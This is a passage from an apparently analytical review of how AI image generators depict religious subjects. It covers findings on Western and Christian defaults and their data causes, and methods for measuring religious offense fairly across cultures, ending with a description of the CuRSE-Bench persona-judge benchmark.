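The man who had complained about Rama explained his objection in terms of *darshan*, the meeting of eyes between worshipper and deity. He believes people earn such encounters through years of discipline, so a video or app that supplies one on demand "borders on blasphemy". Correcting the god's skin colour would not address this objection, and a more lifelike image might strengthen it.

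Yet the same man saw a religious use for generated pictures. In *dhyana*, a form of meditation, worshippers visualize the god they have chosen. He said the scriptures describe the gods only in general terms and devotees should imagine them in their own way, but few people can paint what they imagine. Others liked AI-illustrated stories from scripture or asked chatbots for verses about problems at work. One man used a chatbot as a "loophole" because caste rules forbade him to touch certain scriptures.

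Fifteen interviews can show that an objection exists, but not how common it is. Das and colleagues say that they do not intend their findings to generalize. They found participants partly through their own networks and Facebook groups about Hinduism, and the 29-year-old was the only source for the complaints about Rama and Hanuman, the praise for meditation pictures and the objection to simulated *darshan*. The researchers' statement that imitating such encounters is "essentially unethical in the Hindu faith" therefore goes well beyond their evidence. The interviews also can't show how often generators draw Rama white, or whether the person who made that picture asked for a white Rama.

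### Requests that name no religion

Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, tested what generators draw when the prompt doesn't specify a religion. They made 16,000 images on 160 topics with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, and had people label what the images showed. For neutral prompts about religion, such as "a place of worship", about 83% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained Christian symbols, although Christians make up less than a third of the world's population. They give no separate figure for Flux-1.

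Stable Diffusion 1.5 also drew every wedding and 94% of funerals in a Western setting. When prompted for a religious person, it drew a man in 96% of the pictures and someone the labellers considered white in 66%. Flux-1 drew only elderly men for this prompt, 80% of them white.

The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, may not describe current products. But *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found a similar default in five generators. When a prompt named no country, their pictures looked most like their pictures of the United States.

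Naming a religion can make images alike in a different way. According to *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), generators gave a Christian character a cross, a Jewish character a kippah (a skullcap) and a Mormon character a white shirt and tie. A picture needs some way to show who the character is, but a generator that always gives Jewish characters a kippah will never depict the many Jews who don't wear one.

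### Rituals with something missing

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, tested requests that do specify a culture. They used 983 short prompts about life in ten countries. A language model wrote the prompts from an educational guide to different cultures, and local people then checked them. Four generators (GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1-dev) produced 3,637 images, and three people with the relevant background rated each one.

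In 44% of the ratings, people gave the image less than full marks for matching the prompt. About 68% of these lower ratings involved something the prompt had asked for, 49% involved something it hadn't mentioned but that people from the country would expect, and some involved both. For example, a generator might draw a Hindu couple exchanging vows but leave out the priest and the sacred fire. When the prompt asked for visitors removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple, all four images that the researchers checked showed people walking in with their shoes on, which is disrespectful.

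About 140 of the prompts (14.4%) were about religion, but Nayak and colleagues do not report a separate score for them. The 44% also covers greetings, table manners, family life and holidays. The study's evidence about religion comes from the raters' comments, which showed that the generators frequently misrepresented religious practices in Asian countries. Raters from Iran and Japan complained mostly about errors in details the prompt had not specified, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothing. Raters from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil complained more often that the images did not match what was written in the prompt.

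Local raters sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with the images. Their agreement on how well images matched the prompts was only 0.32 out of 1. One rater objected to a picture of Sikh schoolchildren, saying that Sikh girls don't wear turbans, although some do.

### Crosses at the Last Supper

Generators also repeat conventions when they draw Christian subjects. *Seeing The Words* (Makimei, Wang and van Peursen, 2025) introduces the Visio Divina dataset of 7,116 images, which nine generators made in June 2023. The prompts were the text of four Old Testament passages (the expulsion from Eden, the Tower of Babel, Abraham's near-sacrifice of his son Isaac, and the finding of the baby Moses) and one New Testament passage, the Last Supper.

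Stable Diffusion sometimes put a cross on the wall at the Last Supper, which took place before Jesus was crucified. It even added one to the story of Abraham and Isaac. Some of its images of the Tower of Babel closely resembled Pieter Bruegel's 1563 painting. Midjourney often placed a middle-aged man, presumably Jesus, near the centre of the Last Supper, and its Adam and Eve looked Western. DALL·E 2 mostly failed to illustrate the Bible stories, but for two of them it added halos, angel wings and glass like that in medieval churches, apparently because it had learned to connect biblical language with church decoration.

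The cross beside Abraham is a historical mistake, and it also makes the image the Christian version of the story. Jews and Muslims also revere Abraham and have their own versions. Most Muslims, for example, believe that the son Abraham was told to sacrifice was Ishmael.

Makimei and colleagues scored the generators by comparing their images with European paintings, mostly from the Renaissance and Baroque periods. Images scored higher when they more closely matched the paintings in mood and in the number, age and gender of the people. Midjourney scored highest. The researchers acknowledge that these paintings do not show what ancient Israel looked like. A developer who used this score to improve a generator would be training it to imitate European art.

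Some evidence weighs against a fixed default. In *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination*, van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah (2025) made 417 Midjourney images of the finding of Moses. The images tended to resemble pictures already common online, but people's skin tones varied even when the prompt did not ask for this. The images rarely matched an Islamic tradition in which Pharaoh has seven daughters at the river.

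van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah also ask when a departure from the text is a mistake and when it is creative. Nicolas Poussin's painting of the same scene from 1651 has a European-looking landscape, and many Christians think people should read Bible stories in their own setting. Someone could defend a white Rama in the same way. But Poussin was adapting a story from his own religion for a patron who wanted the painting, while the Bangladeshi man who saw the white Rama had neither made that adaptation nor wanted it.

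### Why the commonest version wins

Part of the explanation is how often a subject appears in the training captions. *CuRe* (2025) counted how often the captions in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, which are public, mentioned particular cultural items. The generator drew celebrations, foods, clothing and peoples more recognizably when captions mentioned them more often. The relationship was weak for art and architecture, possibly because many of those items were rarely mentioned.

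Those captions come disproportionately from a few countries. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) traced English captions in three widely used datasets to the places they mentioned. The United States, Britain and Canada supplied 48.0% of the samples, compared with 3.8% for Africa and 1.8% for South America. The study covered 20 common things, such as houses and flags, so its figures are only indirect evidence about temples and gods.

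Adding training pictures helps only slowly. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on building an image generator, says that the model learned Western concepts, including "Caucasian features", more readily than Eastern ones, and that extra training aimed at the problem did not remove it. It also cites research on related models in which performance improved steadily only when the number of examples grew exponentially. If every tenfold increase brings the same improvement, a model trained on 1,000 pictures of a saint needs 9,000 more for the first improvement and another 90,000 for the second.

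Commercial pictures and aesthetic filters affect which images a model is trained on. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied a program that scores how attractive pictures are. The program helped select the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Of the 1.2 billion images that passed its lowest cutoff, about 36% came from 25 web domains, most of them online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Stock-photo sellers need buyers to recognize the subject at once, so they probably favour obvious symbols such as a cross or a turban.

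Taylor and colleagues also used the program to score pictures of objects in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. The table shows four of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4%) |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 (0.01%) |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) |

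The program gives high scores to realistic paintings and photographs, which puts ceramics, carvings and manuscripts at a disadvantage. Medieval art, much of which is Christian, scored as low as Islamic art, so the program does not simply favour Christianity. But in the web data, images with captions that mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely than average to reach a score of 6.5, and those that mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely. The scores used to train the program came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

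Frequency alone would make a generator draw each version about as often as it appears in the data. Generators often go further, because developers use a setting called guidance that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely at the cost of variety. Tuning on people's preferences can reduce variety too. Suppose that 60% of the training pictures captioned "place of worship" show churches and that four other kinds of building have 10% each. If these steps had the effect of squaring each share, the result would be:

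share of churches = 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 90%

The squaring is only an illustration, but studies have found a lack of variety in generated images. When Nayak and colleagues had Flux draw four images for each prompt, each set of four was about as varied as 1.5 completely different images. Porikli and Porikli found that 99% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.5 made for flattering descriptions of places, such as "a beautiful town", looked Western, compared with about 62% of Google's image results.

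The language model that rewrites prompts can add stereotypes. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* tested this with 8,960 prompts in 15 languages, on 14 subjects that included religion. In DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5, rewritten prompts about the United States stayed closest to those that named no country. For non-Western places, the rewriters used a narrow set of stereotyped words across unrelated subjects. The researchers then gave original and rewritten prompts about four English-speaking settings, including India, to two generators that have no rewriter, and the rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures. A generator that can draw a Bengali Brahmin correctly might therefore receive a rewritten prompt that describes a turban.

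### Inaccurate, disrespectful or forbidden

A developer has to know what is wrong with a picture of a sacred subject before fixing it. The table gives an example of each kind of problem.

| Problem | Example | What could help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | A generic church in place of a particular shrine | More training pictures, better captions or a more detailed prompt | Refusing to draw the shrine |
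| Disrespectful | A sexualized goddess, or Lakshmi threatening viewers | Asking believers what degrades the figure, then changing defaults or limiting uses | Drawing the figure more realistically |
| Forbidden | Any portrait of Muhammad, for Muslims who reject all of them | Declining, or offering calligraphy instead | Any improvement to the portrait |

To make the images more accurate, Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-rated prompts from each country, had Gemini 2.5 Flash add cultural details, and had Flux draw new images. An automated grader's average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. This is weak evidence that the pictures improved, because the grader had already given an average of 7.3 to the prompts that people rated worst. It had also praised a picture of Brazil's Aparecida shrine that a human rater recognized as a generic Catholic church.

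Asking people who know the subject is more reliable, as long as the developer knows which version of it they know. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), evaluators write a short statement about who they are and which culture they belong to before judging at least three images per prompt from each generator. For Hindu subjects, the statement should probably include region and sect, since a Brahmin from North India might see nothing wrong with the turban.

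Das and colleagues recommend that developers avoid having simulated gods speak in the first person or claim to answer the user. Developers could instead present a picture as an aid to devotion. This would rule out Lakshmi's threats but still let someone make a picture for meditation.

The white Rama shows why the diagnosis matters. The developer can correct the skin colour if the picture is inaccurate, but treating Rama as a forbidden subject and blocking his name would deny the man who complained the images he wanted for *dhyana*.

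## How can offense be compared across cultures?

Suppose people in country A give a mocking picture of a saint an average offensiveness rating of 3.8 out of 5, while people in country B give it 3.0. People in A may be more offended, but they may also be more willing to use high numbers, or their language's word for "offensive" may be milder than the word in B's. A developer who assumed that people in A were more offended could block pictures in A that bother people there no more than they bother people in B.

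### Four questions with different answers

A researcher who wants to know what people think of a picture could ask any of these questions:

1. Does this picture offend you?
2. Would it offend other people in your community?
3. Is it wrong to make this picture?
4. Should an image generator refuse to make it?

One person can give different answers to all four. A Muslim art historian might love the Tabriz painting of Muhammad, expect it to upset many people at her mosque, and want generators to be able to make similar images. A Catholic might be offended by an advertisement that uses Mary to sell shoes and think it wrong to make one, but oppose a ban because he values free speech. An atheist in a religious town might have no objection to a cartoon of a prophet but want generators to refuse to make it because he fears a riot. The Philadelphia students in the 1993 interviews were likewise bothered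 by far more acts than they wanted to stop.

The second question asks for a prediction, which researchers can check. If most Catholics in a city say a picture would offend other Catholics there, but few say it offends them, they are probably wrong about each other. The form would have to define "community", since a person's family, congregation and country may all react differently. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* applies a similar check to religious belief, using people's descriptions of their own beliefs alongside descriptions by their peers.

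The third question should specify who would be doing wrong. Some Muslims may think the rule against depicting Muhammad binds everyone, while others may think it binds only Muslims. The fourth question should specify whether the generator would refuse everyone or only some users, and whether it would refuse all images of the subject or only insulting ones.

Some people will have no real opinion, particularly about the fourth question, which few have had reason to consider. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who train chatbots on human ratings tend to ignore this problem. It cites a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions months apart and often gave nearly unrelated answers. In two datasets of ratings for chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters changed the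 majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A form about sacred images should therefore offer "no opinion" as an answer and show a few pictures again later to see whether people answer the same way.

Raters may understand the question differently. One may take "offensive" to mean "upsetting to me", another "insulting to a group" and a third "against religious law". Repeating pictures will not reveal this, because each rater could still answer consistently. Where interpretations differ, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question instead of attributing the different answers to different values.

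### Translation and habits of answering

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. Arabic news reports usually describe the Danish cartoons of Muhammad as *musi'a*, meaning insulting or abusive. A survey that used this word for "offensive" might get low offensiveness ratings for a reverent painting of Muhammad, even from people who consider the painting *haram*, or religiously forbidden. The English word "offensive" could cover both insulting and forbidden images.

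*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) cites research on aptitude tests in which translation made questions easier or harder by changing the difficulty of the language, the format or the familiarity of the subject. Questions about norms may be especially prone to such shifts. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a two-language survey about AI agents that contact people on dating sites. Questions about using one's own agent worked equivalently in both languages, but two questions about being contacted by someone else's agent did not. The paper suggests that questions about being contacted depend on ideas about politeness and what seems strange, which vary between cultures. Questions about offense also depend on such ideas.

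Sometimes even a perfect translation does not help, because the concept itself differs between cultures. *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing* gives the example of believing that outside forces control one's life. Researchers found that this belief has negative connotations in individualistic cultures but positive ones in collectivistic cultures.

To measure the effect of translation, researchers also need to know how much answers vary without it. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias in language models, measures how much scores differ when the same test is repeated in the same language. A survey could randomly assign bilingual people to one of two languages and give a separate group the same form twice. If answers differed as much between two English forms as between English and Arabic, translation would be an unlikely cause of the difference.

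People also have habits in how they use rating scales, which psychologists call response styles. Some tend to agree with whatever the form says, some prefer the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. A person who avoids the ends might not give the top rating even to the most offensive picture they have ever seen. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* (Menold, Biddle and colleagues, 2023) cites research linking these habits to education and culture.

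### Three levels of measurement invariance

To test a scale for measurement invariance (whether it works the same way in every group), researchers usually ask several questions that should all reflect one underlying concern, such as how strongly a person objects to sacrilege. The standard model treats each answer as a simple sum:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of concern + error

The loading measures how much the answer rises as the concern gets stronger. The intercept is the answer predicted for someone whose concern is zero. Suppose people in countries A and B all have a concern of 2, and the loading is 1 in both. If the intercept is 1.8 in A and 1.0 in B, their average answers will be 3.8 and 3.0, even though they object equally strongly.

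*A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) describes three levels of invariance. Each level includes the requirements of the one above it in the table.

| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can compare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same concern | No scores | Whether "sacrilege" is a single concern in both countries |
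| Metric | The loadings as well | Correlations and patterns | Whether objections rise with observance more steeply in A than in B |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores | Whether people in A object more strongly than people in B |

Claims that one country is more easily offended than another require scalar invariance, which often fails. Menold and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which none of the personality questionnaires studied had scalar invariance across ethnic groups. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* found configural and metric invariance between Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples on all its scales, but not scalar invariance. Its researchers could therefore compare the two groups' correlations, but had to be cautious about comparing their averages.

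The type of invariance that fails can hint at the cause. According to Menold and colleagues, a preference for the ends of the scale tends to show up as a failure of metric invariance, while a tendency to agree with everything shows up as a failure of scalar invariance. Researchers can then drop a faulty question or exclude a group that answered very differently. Fischer and Karl consider it perfectly reasonable to conclude that two groups' scores are not comparable, and wish more researchers would do so.

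Studies of offensive pictures often ask only one question about each picture, which makes it difficult to test for measurement invariance. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a method for single-question surveys but recommends against it when several questions are available. It is better to have everyone rate many of the same pictures and treat each picture as a question.

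### A model of a single rating

A rating depends on the picture, the person and how that person uses the scale. One way to combine these is:

logit P(rating of image j by rater i is at least k) = s_j + g_cj + u_i − t_ck

The logit is a way of rewriting a probability so that it can take any value. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, higher probabilities have positive logits and lower ones have negative logits. The other terms are:

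- s_j, how offensive image j is in general
- g_cj, how much extra offense the image causes in the rater's culture, c
- u_i, how severe rater i is compared with other people in that culture
- t_ck, how much offense people in culture c must feel before they give a rating of k or higher

A mocking picture of Krishna might have a moderate s and a high g among Hindus. If people in one culture are reluctant to give a 5, their t for that rating is high.

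*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applies a similar model to text. It combines the answers to ten questions about each comment into one hate speech score, after adjusting for how severely each rater judges. Its formula has no equivalent of g, so if a comment outraged only one religious group, the formula could only treat that as error.

### Why the model needs anchor images

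Ratings alone cannot separate g from t. Add the same number, *a*, to g for every image in one culture and to t for every point on that culture's scale:

(g_cj + a) − (t_ck + a) = g_cj − t_ck

The *a* cancels out, so the model predicts the same ratings as before. The table shows two explanations for why people in A are more likely than people in B to rate a picture at least 4 out of 5. In both, the picture's general offensiveness is 0.5 and the rater has average severity.

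| | People in A are more offended | People in A use high ratings more readily |
|---|---|---|
| Extra offense in A | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold for a 4 in A | 1 | 0 |
| Extra offense in B | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold for a 4 in B | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least 4 in A | 62% | 62% |
| Chance of at least 4 in B | 38% | 38% |

Collecting a million more ratings would not help, because both explanations predict the same results. (Rater severity causes the same problem, which is why the model defines u in comparison with other people in the same culture.)

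Researchers can use anchor images to separate differences in offense from differences in how people use the rating scale. Anchor images are pictures that researchers assume to be equally offensive in every culture. If this assumption holds and people in one culture still rate the anchors higher than people in another do, the gap comes from how they use the scale. Researchers can estimate that gap from the anchors and adjust for it when they compare ratings of other pictures.

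In the saint example, A's average rating was 3.8 and B's was 3.0. If people in A also rate the anchors 0.8 points higher, the apparent difference vanishes:

(3.8 − 3.0) − 0.8 = 0

If they rate the anchors only 0.3 points higher, a difference of 0.5 remains. Subtracting averages like this only roughly approximates the full model, partly because ratings cannot go above 5.

Some comparisons don't need anchors. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) cites a proof for a related model that researchers can compare the differences between pairs of questions across groups, even when they can't compare individual questions. The same applies here, because t cancels out when researchers subtract one picture's rating from another's within a culture. Suppose people in A rate a mocking cartoon of Muhammad 4.0 and a reverent portrait 3.7, while people in B rate them 3.8 and 1.8. Mockery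 adds 0.3 points in A and 2.0 in B. This suggests that people in A object mainly to depicting Muhammad at all, and people in B mainly to insulting him. A developer deciding whether to allow reverent portraits may find that more useful than knowing which culture is more offended overall.

Even this comparison assumes that people in A and B respond similarly to an increase in offensiveness, which is roughly what metric invariance requires.

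### Do neutral anchors exist for sacred subjects?

Choosing the wrong anchors can be worse than having none. Suppose people in A rate the anchors 0.8 points higher, but 0.5 points of that gap is a real difference in offense. Subtracting the full 0.8 would then understate A's offense at every other picture by 0.5 points. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that badly chosen anchors make researchers more likely to find false differences and to miss real ones.

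Many pictures that look neutral to a secular European are not neutral everywhere. A family dog on a bed, a plate of ham, the sole of a shoe or a woman with bare shoulders could each bother some religious people. Almost everyone would give a picture of a chair the lowest rating, so those ratings wouldn't show when people choose a 4 rather than a 5. Good anchors would have to be quite offensive, and equally offensive to everyone.

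Pictures of cruelty to animals or a vandalized school might come close to a perfect anchor, which would offend people equally in every culture. But a person may use the scale differently for cruelty than for sacrilege, for example because their religion teaches them to speak strongly against blasphemy. An anchor showing a sacred subject would avoid this problem, but its offensiveness would almost certainly depend on the rater's religion. So probably no single picture is a perfect anchor for sacred subjects.

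Researchers could try several anchors and check whether they agree. If people in A rated pictures of cruelty, vandalism and rotten food about 0.8 points higher than people in B did, but pictures of swearing only 0.1 points higher, the swearing pictures would be a suspect anchor. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because people in A might really be more offended by all of the pictures. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding questions that work differently between groups, similarly notes that researchers who are unsure of their anchors can confuse faults in the questions with real differences between people. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with different sets of anchors and report the whole range of results.

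### Do religious people rate the same thing?

The model also assumes that pictures have a general offensiveness that everyone perceives to some extent. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) object to forcing people onto a single scale like this because it treats a group's different view as error.

One study analysed 107,620 online comments that people had rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity. It tested how well each group's scores predicted whether other people would find a comment toxic. The link was consistently weaker for groups who said that religion was important to them. An earlier analysis of the same data had found that religious people tended to give higher scores. If they were merely stricter, their scores should still rise and fall with everyone else's, so they may have been reacting to something that other people did not consider toxic.

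Another possible explanation is that some groups' ratings were less consistent, which would also weaken the link. Mishra and colleagues recommend interviewing people because numbers cannot show why groups differ.

The g term partly answers the objection, because it allows for each culture's own view of each picture. But if g is large for most pictures, the general offensiveness score s is just an average of whoever took part, and adding more Hindus or more atheists to the study would change it. Researchers should then report each group's results separately and not calculate s.

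### A database of moral pictures

*The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* is the most obvious existing source of pictures for such a study. To build it, Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) asked 476 people to find photographs online that represented moral ideas such as "theft", "tradition" and "sanctity / degradation". They then added some of their own and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 2,941. Another 2,716 people rated these from 1 to 5 on eight questions, including whether a photograph showed something immoral or praiseworthy. Each photograph received about 35 ratings per question.

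None of the questions was about offense. The closest was how much a photograph made people think about "SANCTITY / DEGRADATION", from "not at all" to "very much". A photograph of pilgrims at a shrine and one of somebody smashing the shrine could both score 5. The answers about immorality would help to tell them apart, but a picture can offend someone without showing anything immoral, as a respectful portrait of Muhammad would.

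Crone and colleagues also excluded cartoons and other non-photographic images from their database, as well as pictures showing famous people or prominent text. This was sensible for a general database, but it leaves out most of the pictures that matter here, such as the Danish cartoons.

The raters were 1,812 Americans and 904 undergraduates at an Australian university. Crone and colleagues made sure that liberals, conservatives and moderates rated every photograph, but they did not balance the raters by religion, and they acknowledge that religiosity would affect the ratings. A researcher would therefore have to test the database's photographs in other countries before using them as anchors.

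The study design used by Crone and colleagues is still worth copying in some respects. Each person rated only 30 to 40 photographs, in random order, and every set included the same two pictures, a thunderstorm and the scales of justice. Crone and colleagues included these two to give everyone a common context, not to correct for differences in how people used the rating scale. Shared pictures could serve both purposes if some of them were more offensive.

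### Anchoring vignettes

A vignette is a short description of an imaginary situation. Researchers ask people to rate their own experience and then several vignettes on the same scale. If two people rate the same vignette differently, the researchers assume that the two people use the scale differently, and adjust their other ratings to account for this.

Menold and colleagues tested this with refugees in Germany, 183 of whom answered in English and 121 in Arabic. The survey asked about their last visit to a doctor, including how clean the building was. In the best cleanliness vignette, Sebastian has a private hospital room that staff clean every day. In the worst, Helmut shares a dormitory with 30 other patients, the toilets smell, and he catches a skin infection.

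The simplest adjustment replaces each rating with its position among that person's ratings of the vignettes. Suppose one person rates two vignettes 2 and 4 and a picture 4, while another rates the same vignettes 1 and 3 and the picture 3. Both find the picture as offensive as the second vignette, so its adjusted score is the same for both people.

Before the adjustment, the refugees' answers failed the tests for all three levels of invariance (configural, metric and scalar). Afterwards they passed the configural and metric tests, and passed the scalar test in one type of analysis. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and education did not work as well. These results are encouraging but not proof, since a sample of about 300 can easily pass a test that a larger one would fail. Menold and colleagues also report mixed results from earlier studies of school surveys.

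Vignettes about offense could describe someone who accidentally hangs a religious calendar upside down, someone who draws a moustache on a saint in a textbook, and someone who smears dirt on a statue while worshippers watch. The method assumes that everyone agrees on how serious each vignette is. That assumption is reasonable for vignettes about hospital toilets, because nearly everyone prefers clean ones, but a Protestant who opposes religious statues may not think that smearing one with dirt is the worst of the three acts. Vignettes therefore have the same weakness as anchor images, though they are easier to adapt and don't require anyone to look at an offensive picture.

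Vignettes also make a survey longer. Seven questions with five vignettes each would require 35 vignettes, so a study of sacred images would probably have to limit itself to a few vignettes for a single question.

### Asking people about their own culture

The CuRe benchmark included a survey about offense. Three image generators drew 300 cultural items, including religious buildings, from 64 countries and regions. For each item, three people of the matching nationality then rated from 1 to 5 whether the picture seemed "offensive or harmful to you" and explained why.

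Pictures by FLUX.1 received an average rating of 1.55 for items from Asia, 1.37 for Africa and 1.29 for Europe. FLUX.1 may have drawn Asian items more offensively, or Asian raters may have been more easily offended or readier to use high numbers. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations, because people rated only pictures of items from their own countries, so raters from different continents never judged the same picture.

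The question also combines offense with harm and covers only the rater's own reaction. The researchers left "offensive" undefined to avoid influencing raters, but they explained "stereotypical" because people in a trial had understood it so differently. Raters probably understood "offensive" in different ways as well.

The written explanations revealed ratings that made little sense. One Norwegian rated a picture meant to show a *bunad*, a Norwegian folk costume, 5 out of 5 for how representative it was of their country, but explained that it showed a landscape and no costume. Without the explanation, the researchers would have counted this as high praise for the costume.

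### Whom a better study should recruit

A study of sacred images should recruit people by religious tradition and observance as well as by country, since country alone is a poor guide to faith. Researchers could start with India, Britain and Kenya, for example, which all have communities of Sunni Muslims, Shia Muslims, Catholics and Hindus. If they recruited 200 people from each tradition in each country, half of them more observant and half less, the study would need 2,400 participants, plus perhaps 100 people with no religion in each country. Researchers could then compare Sunnis with Hindus in Kenya, or Catholics in India with Catholics in Britain. Many people in all three countries speak English, so they could also test the effect of language by randomly giving some bilingual participants the form in Hindi or Swahili instead of English.

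This design has limits. Hindus in Kenya are a small minority, mostly of Indian descent, and may feel more vulnerable to mockery than Hindus in India. None of the three countries has a Muslim majority, so a second stage should include places such as Egypt, Indonesia and, if it is safe, Iran. Studying Orthodox Christians and Buddhists would require still other countries.

Researchers should measure observance with several questions, such as how often people pray and whether they follow religious rules about food and dress. Someone who rarely attends a mosque may still feel strongly about pictures of Muhammad.

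The study should also include dissenters, such as religious artists, reformers, and people who disagree with their leaders or have left the religion. Recruiting only through temples and churches would miss many of them. Researchers could recruit extra dissenters to learn more about their views, then give each one less weight in the group's average so that they do not count for more than their real share. Answers would have to be kept confidential because admitting to such views is dangerous in some places.

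### What the pictures should vary

To find out what people object to, researchers should vary the subject, form and purpose separately, as in this example:

| Subject | Form | Purpose, given in a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Muhammad | Traditional portrait with a visible face | History textbook |
| Jesus | Veiled figure or symbol | Advertisement |
| Krishna | Caricature | Post attacking the figure's admirers |
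| Napoleon | | |

Combining every option gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions. If each participant rated a random 12 of these, each group of 100 would provide about 33 ratings per version. The Socio-Moral Image Database has a similar number of ratings per photograph, which was enough to estimate the average for most photographs to within about half a point. Devotional use matters too, but it makes little sense for a caricature, so researchers could test it separately.

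The same portrait of Jesus would appear with each caption, so any difference in reactions to the textbook and the advertisement would have to come from the purpose. Reactions to mockery of Napoleon would show how people respond when the target is a famous person they do not worship. He is an imperfect comparison, since a Spanish or Haitian participant may have strong feelings about him.

Everyone should also rate the same few anchors. For each picture, researchers should ask all four questions in random order and invite people to explain at least some of their answers.

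### Reporting more than an average

Two groups can give a picture the same average offense rating and still need very different treatment. Suppose all 100 people in one group rate its offensiveness 3 out of 5, while in another group 50 people rate it 1 and 50 rate it 5. Both averages are 3, but half of the second group is outraged. Researchers should therefore publish how many people chose each rating, broken down by tradition, level of observance and country, and how many wanted a generator to refuse to make the picture.

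Crone and colleagues suggest that ratings of a picture might vary widely because the picture is ambiguous, because people have mixed feelings about it, or because they disagree. Asking participants whom the picture shows would help identify ambiguity, since someone who doesn't recognize Jesus has no reason to object. Separate ratings for reverence and offensiveness would reveal mixed feelings. Any remaining variation is more likely to be real disagreement, and the group association index could then show whether people agree more with others in their tradition than with outsiders.

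### Protecting the people who take part

A study of offense will probably upset some participants, so they should know what kinds of pictures to expect before they agree to take part. Researchers could describe each picture in words first and show it only to people who choose to see it. Anyone should be able to skip a picture without losing pay.

Skipping will make the results understate offense, because the people who would be most offended are the most likely to skip. Suppose 30% of a group refuse to look at a picture they would have rated 5, while the other 70% rate it 3 on average. The group's true average is 3.6, but the researchers would report 3.0. They should therefore publish how many people skipped each picture and ask those people to rate its description instead.

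Descriptions are an imperfect substitute for pictures. Crone and colleagues cite research suggesting that people give weight to different moral values when they read about something than when they see it. To estimate this effect, researchers could ask people who are willing to see the pictures to rate the descriptions too, though they may differ from people who are unwilling.

Researchers should leave some pictures out of the study, such as secret-sacred Aboriginal designs. They should ask members of each tradition to review the plan, and could use existing paintings of Muhammad instead of generating new ones.

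## Can language models stand in for people from different cultures as judges of offense?

Recruiting thousands of people by religion, observance and country is slow and expensive, and a developer can't repeat it for every new picture. Some researchers therefore use persona judges, language models instructed to rate content as a person from a named culture would.

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested persona judges on requests for pictures that are offensive in one region but look ordinary elsewhere, for example because a colour or gesture has a local meaning. The judges gave these requests higher harm scores when they had knowledge of the right region. But the study did not compare these scores with people's ratings, and studies that made this comparison found that personas often exaggerate what a group finds offensive.

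### How the researchers built CuRSE-Bench

Jang and colleagues started with a list of symbols, gestures and practices that have a documented harmful meaning somewhere. Each entry needed at least two independent sources, such as a catalogue of hate symbols, a legal register or a scholarly book. Two student researchers per region, at least one a native speaker, checked every entry. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 out of 1. The team removed entries whose meaning people in the region dispute.

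A language model then wrote 10,709 culture-specific prompts from 1,452 of these entries. Another 2,648 control prompts describe harm that anyone would recognize, such as ordinary violence or fraud. The prompts cover ten kinds of harm in East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America.

At least one native speaker reviewed each culture-specific prompt, and the researchers kept only those that the reviewer confirmed as harmful in the region. The reviewers were 26 unpaid volunteers. Two Egyptians and one person from the United Arab Emirates reviewed the 1,533 prompts for the Middle East, some of which concern other places such as Saudi Arabia, Iran and Pakistan. One Brazilian and one Argentine reviewed the 1,893 prompts for South America. The researchers recorded the volunteers' names, affiliations, email addresses and regions, but not their religion.

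### Scores with and without a persona

Seven judges, all running on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every prompt. Six were each given the persona of an anthropologist who specializes in one region, along with a paragraph about its history, religion and taboos. The seventh had no persona. For the main results, the judges read a description of the scene instead of seeing a picture. They rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the scene exemplified a kind of harm that the researchers had named.

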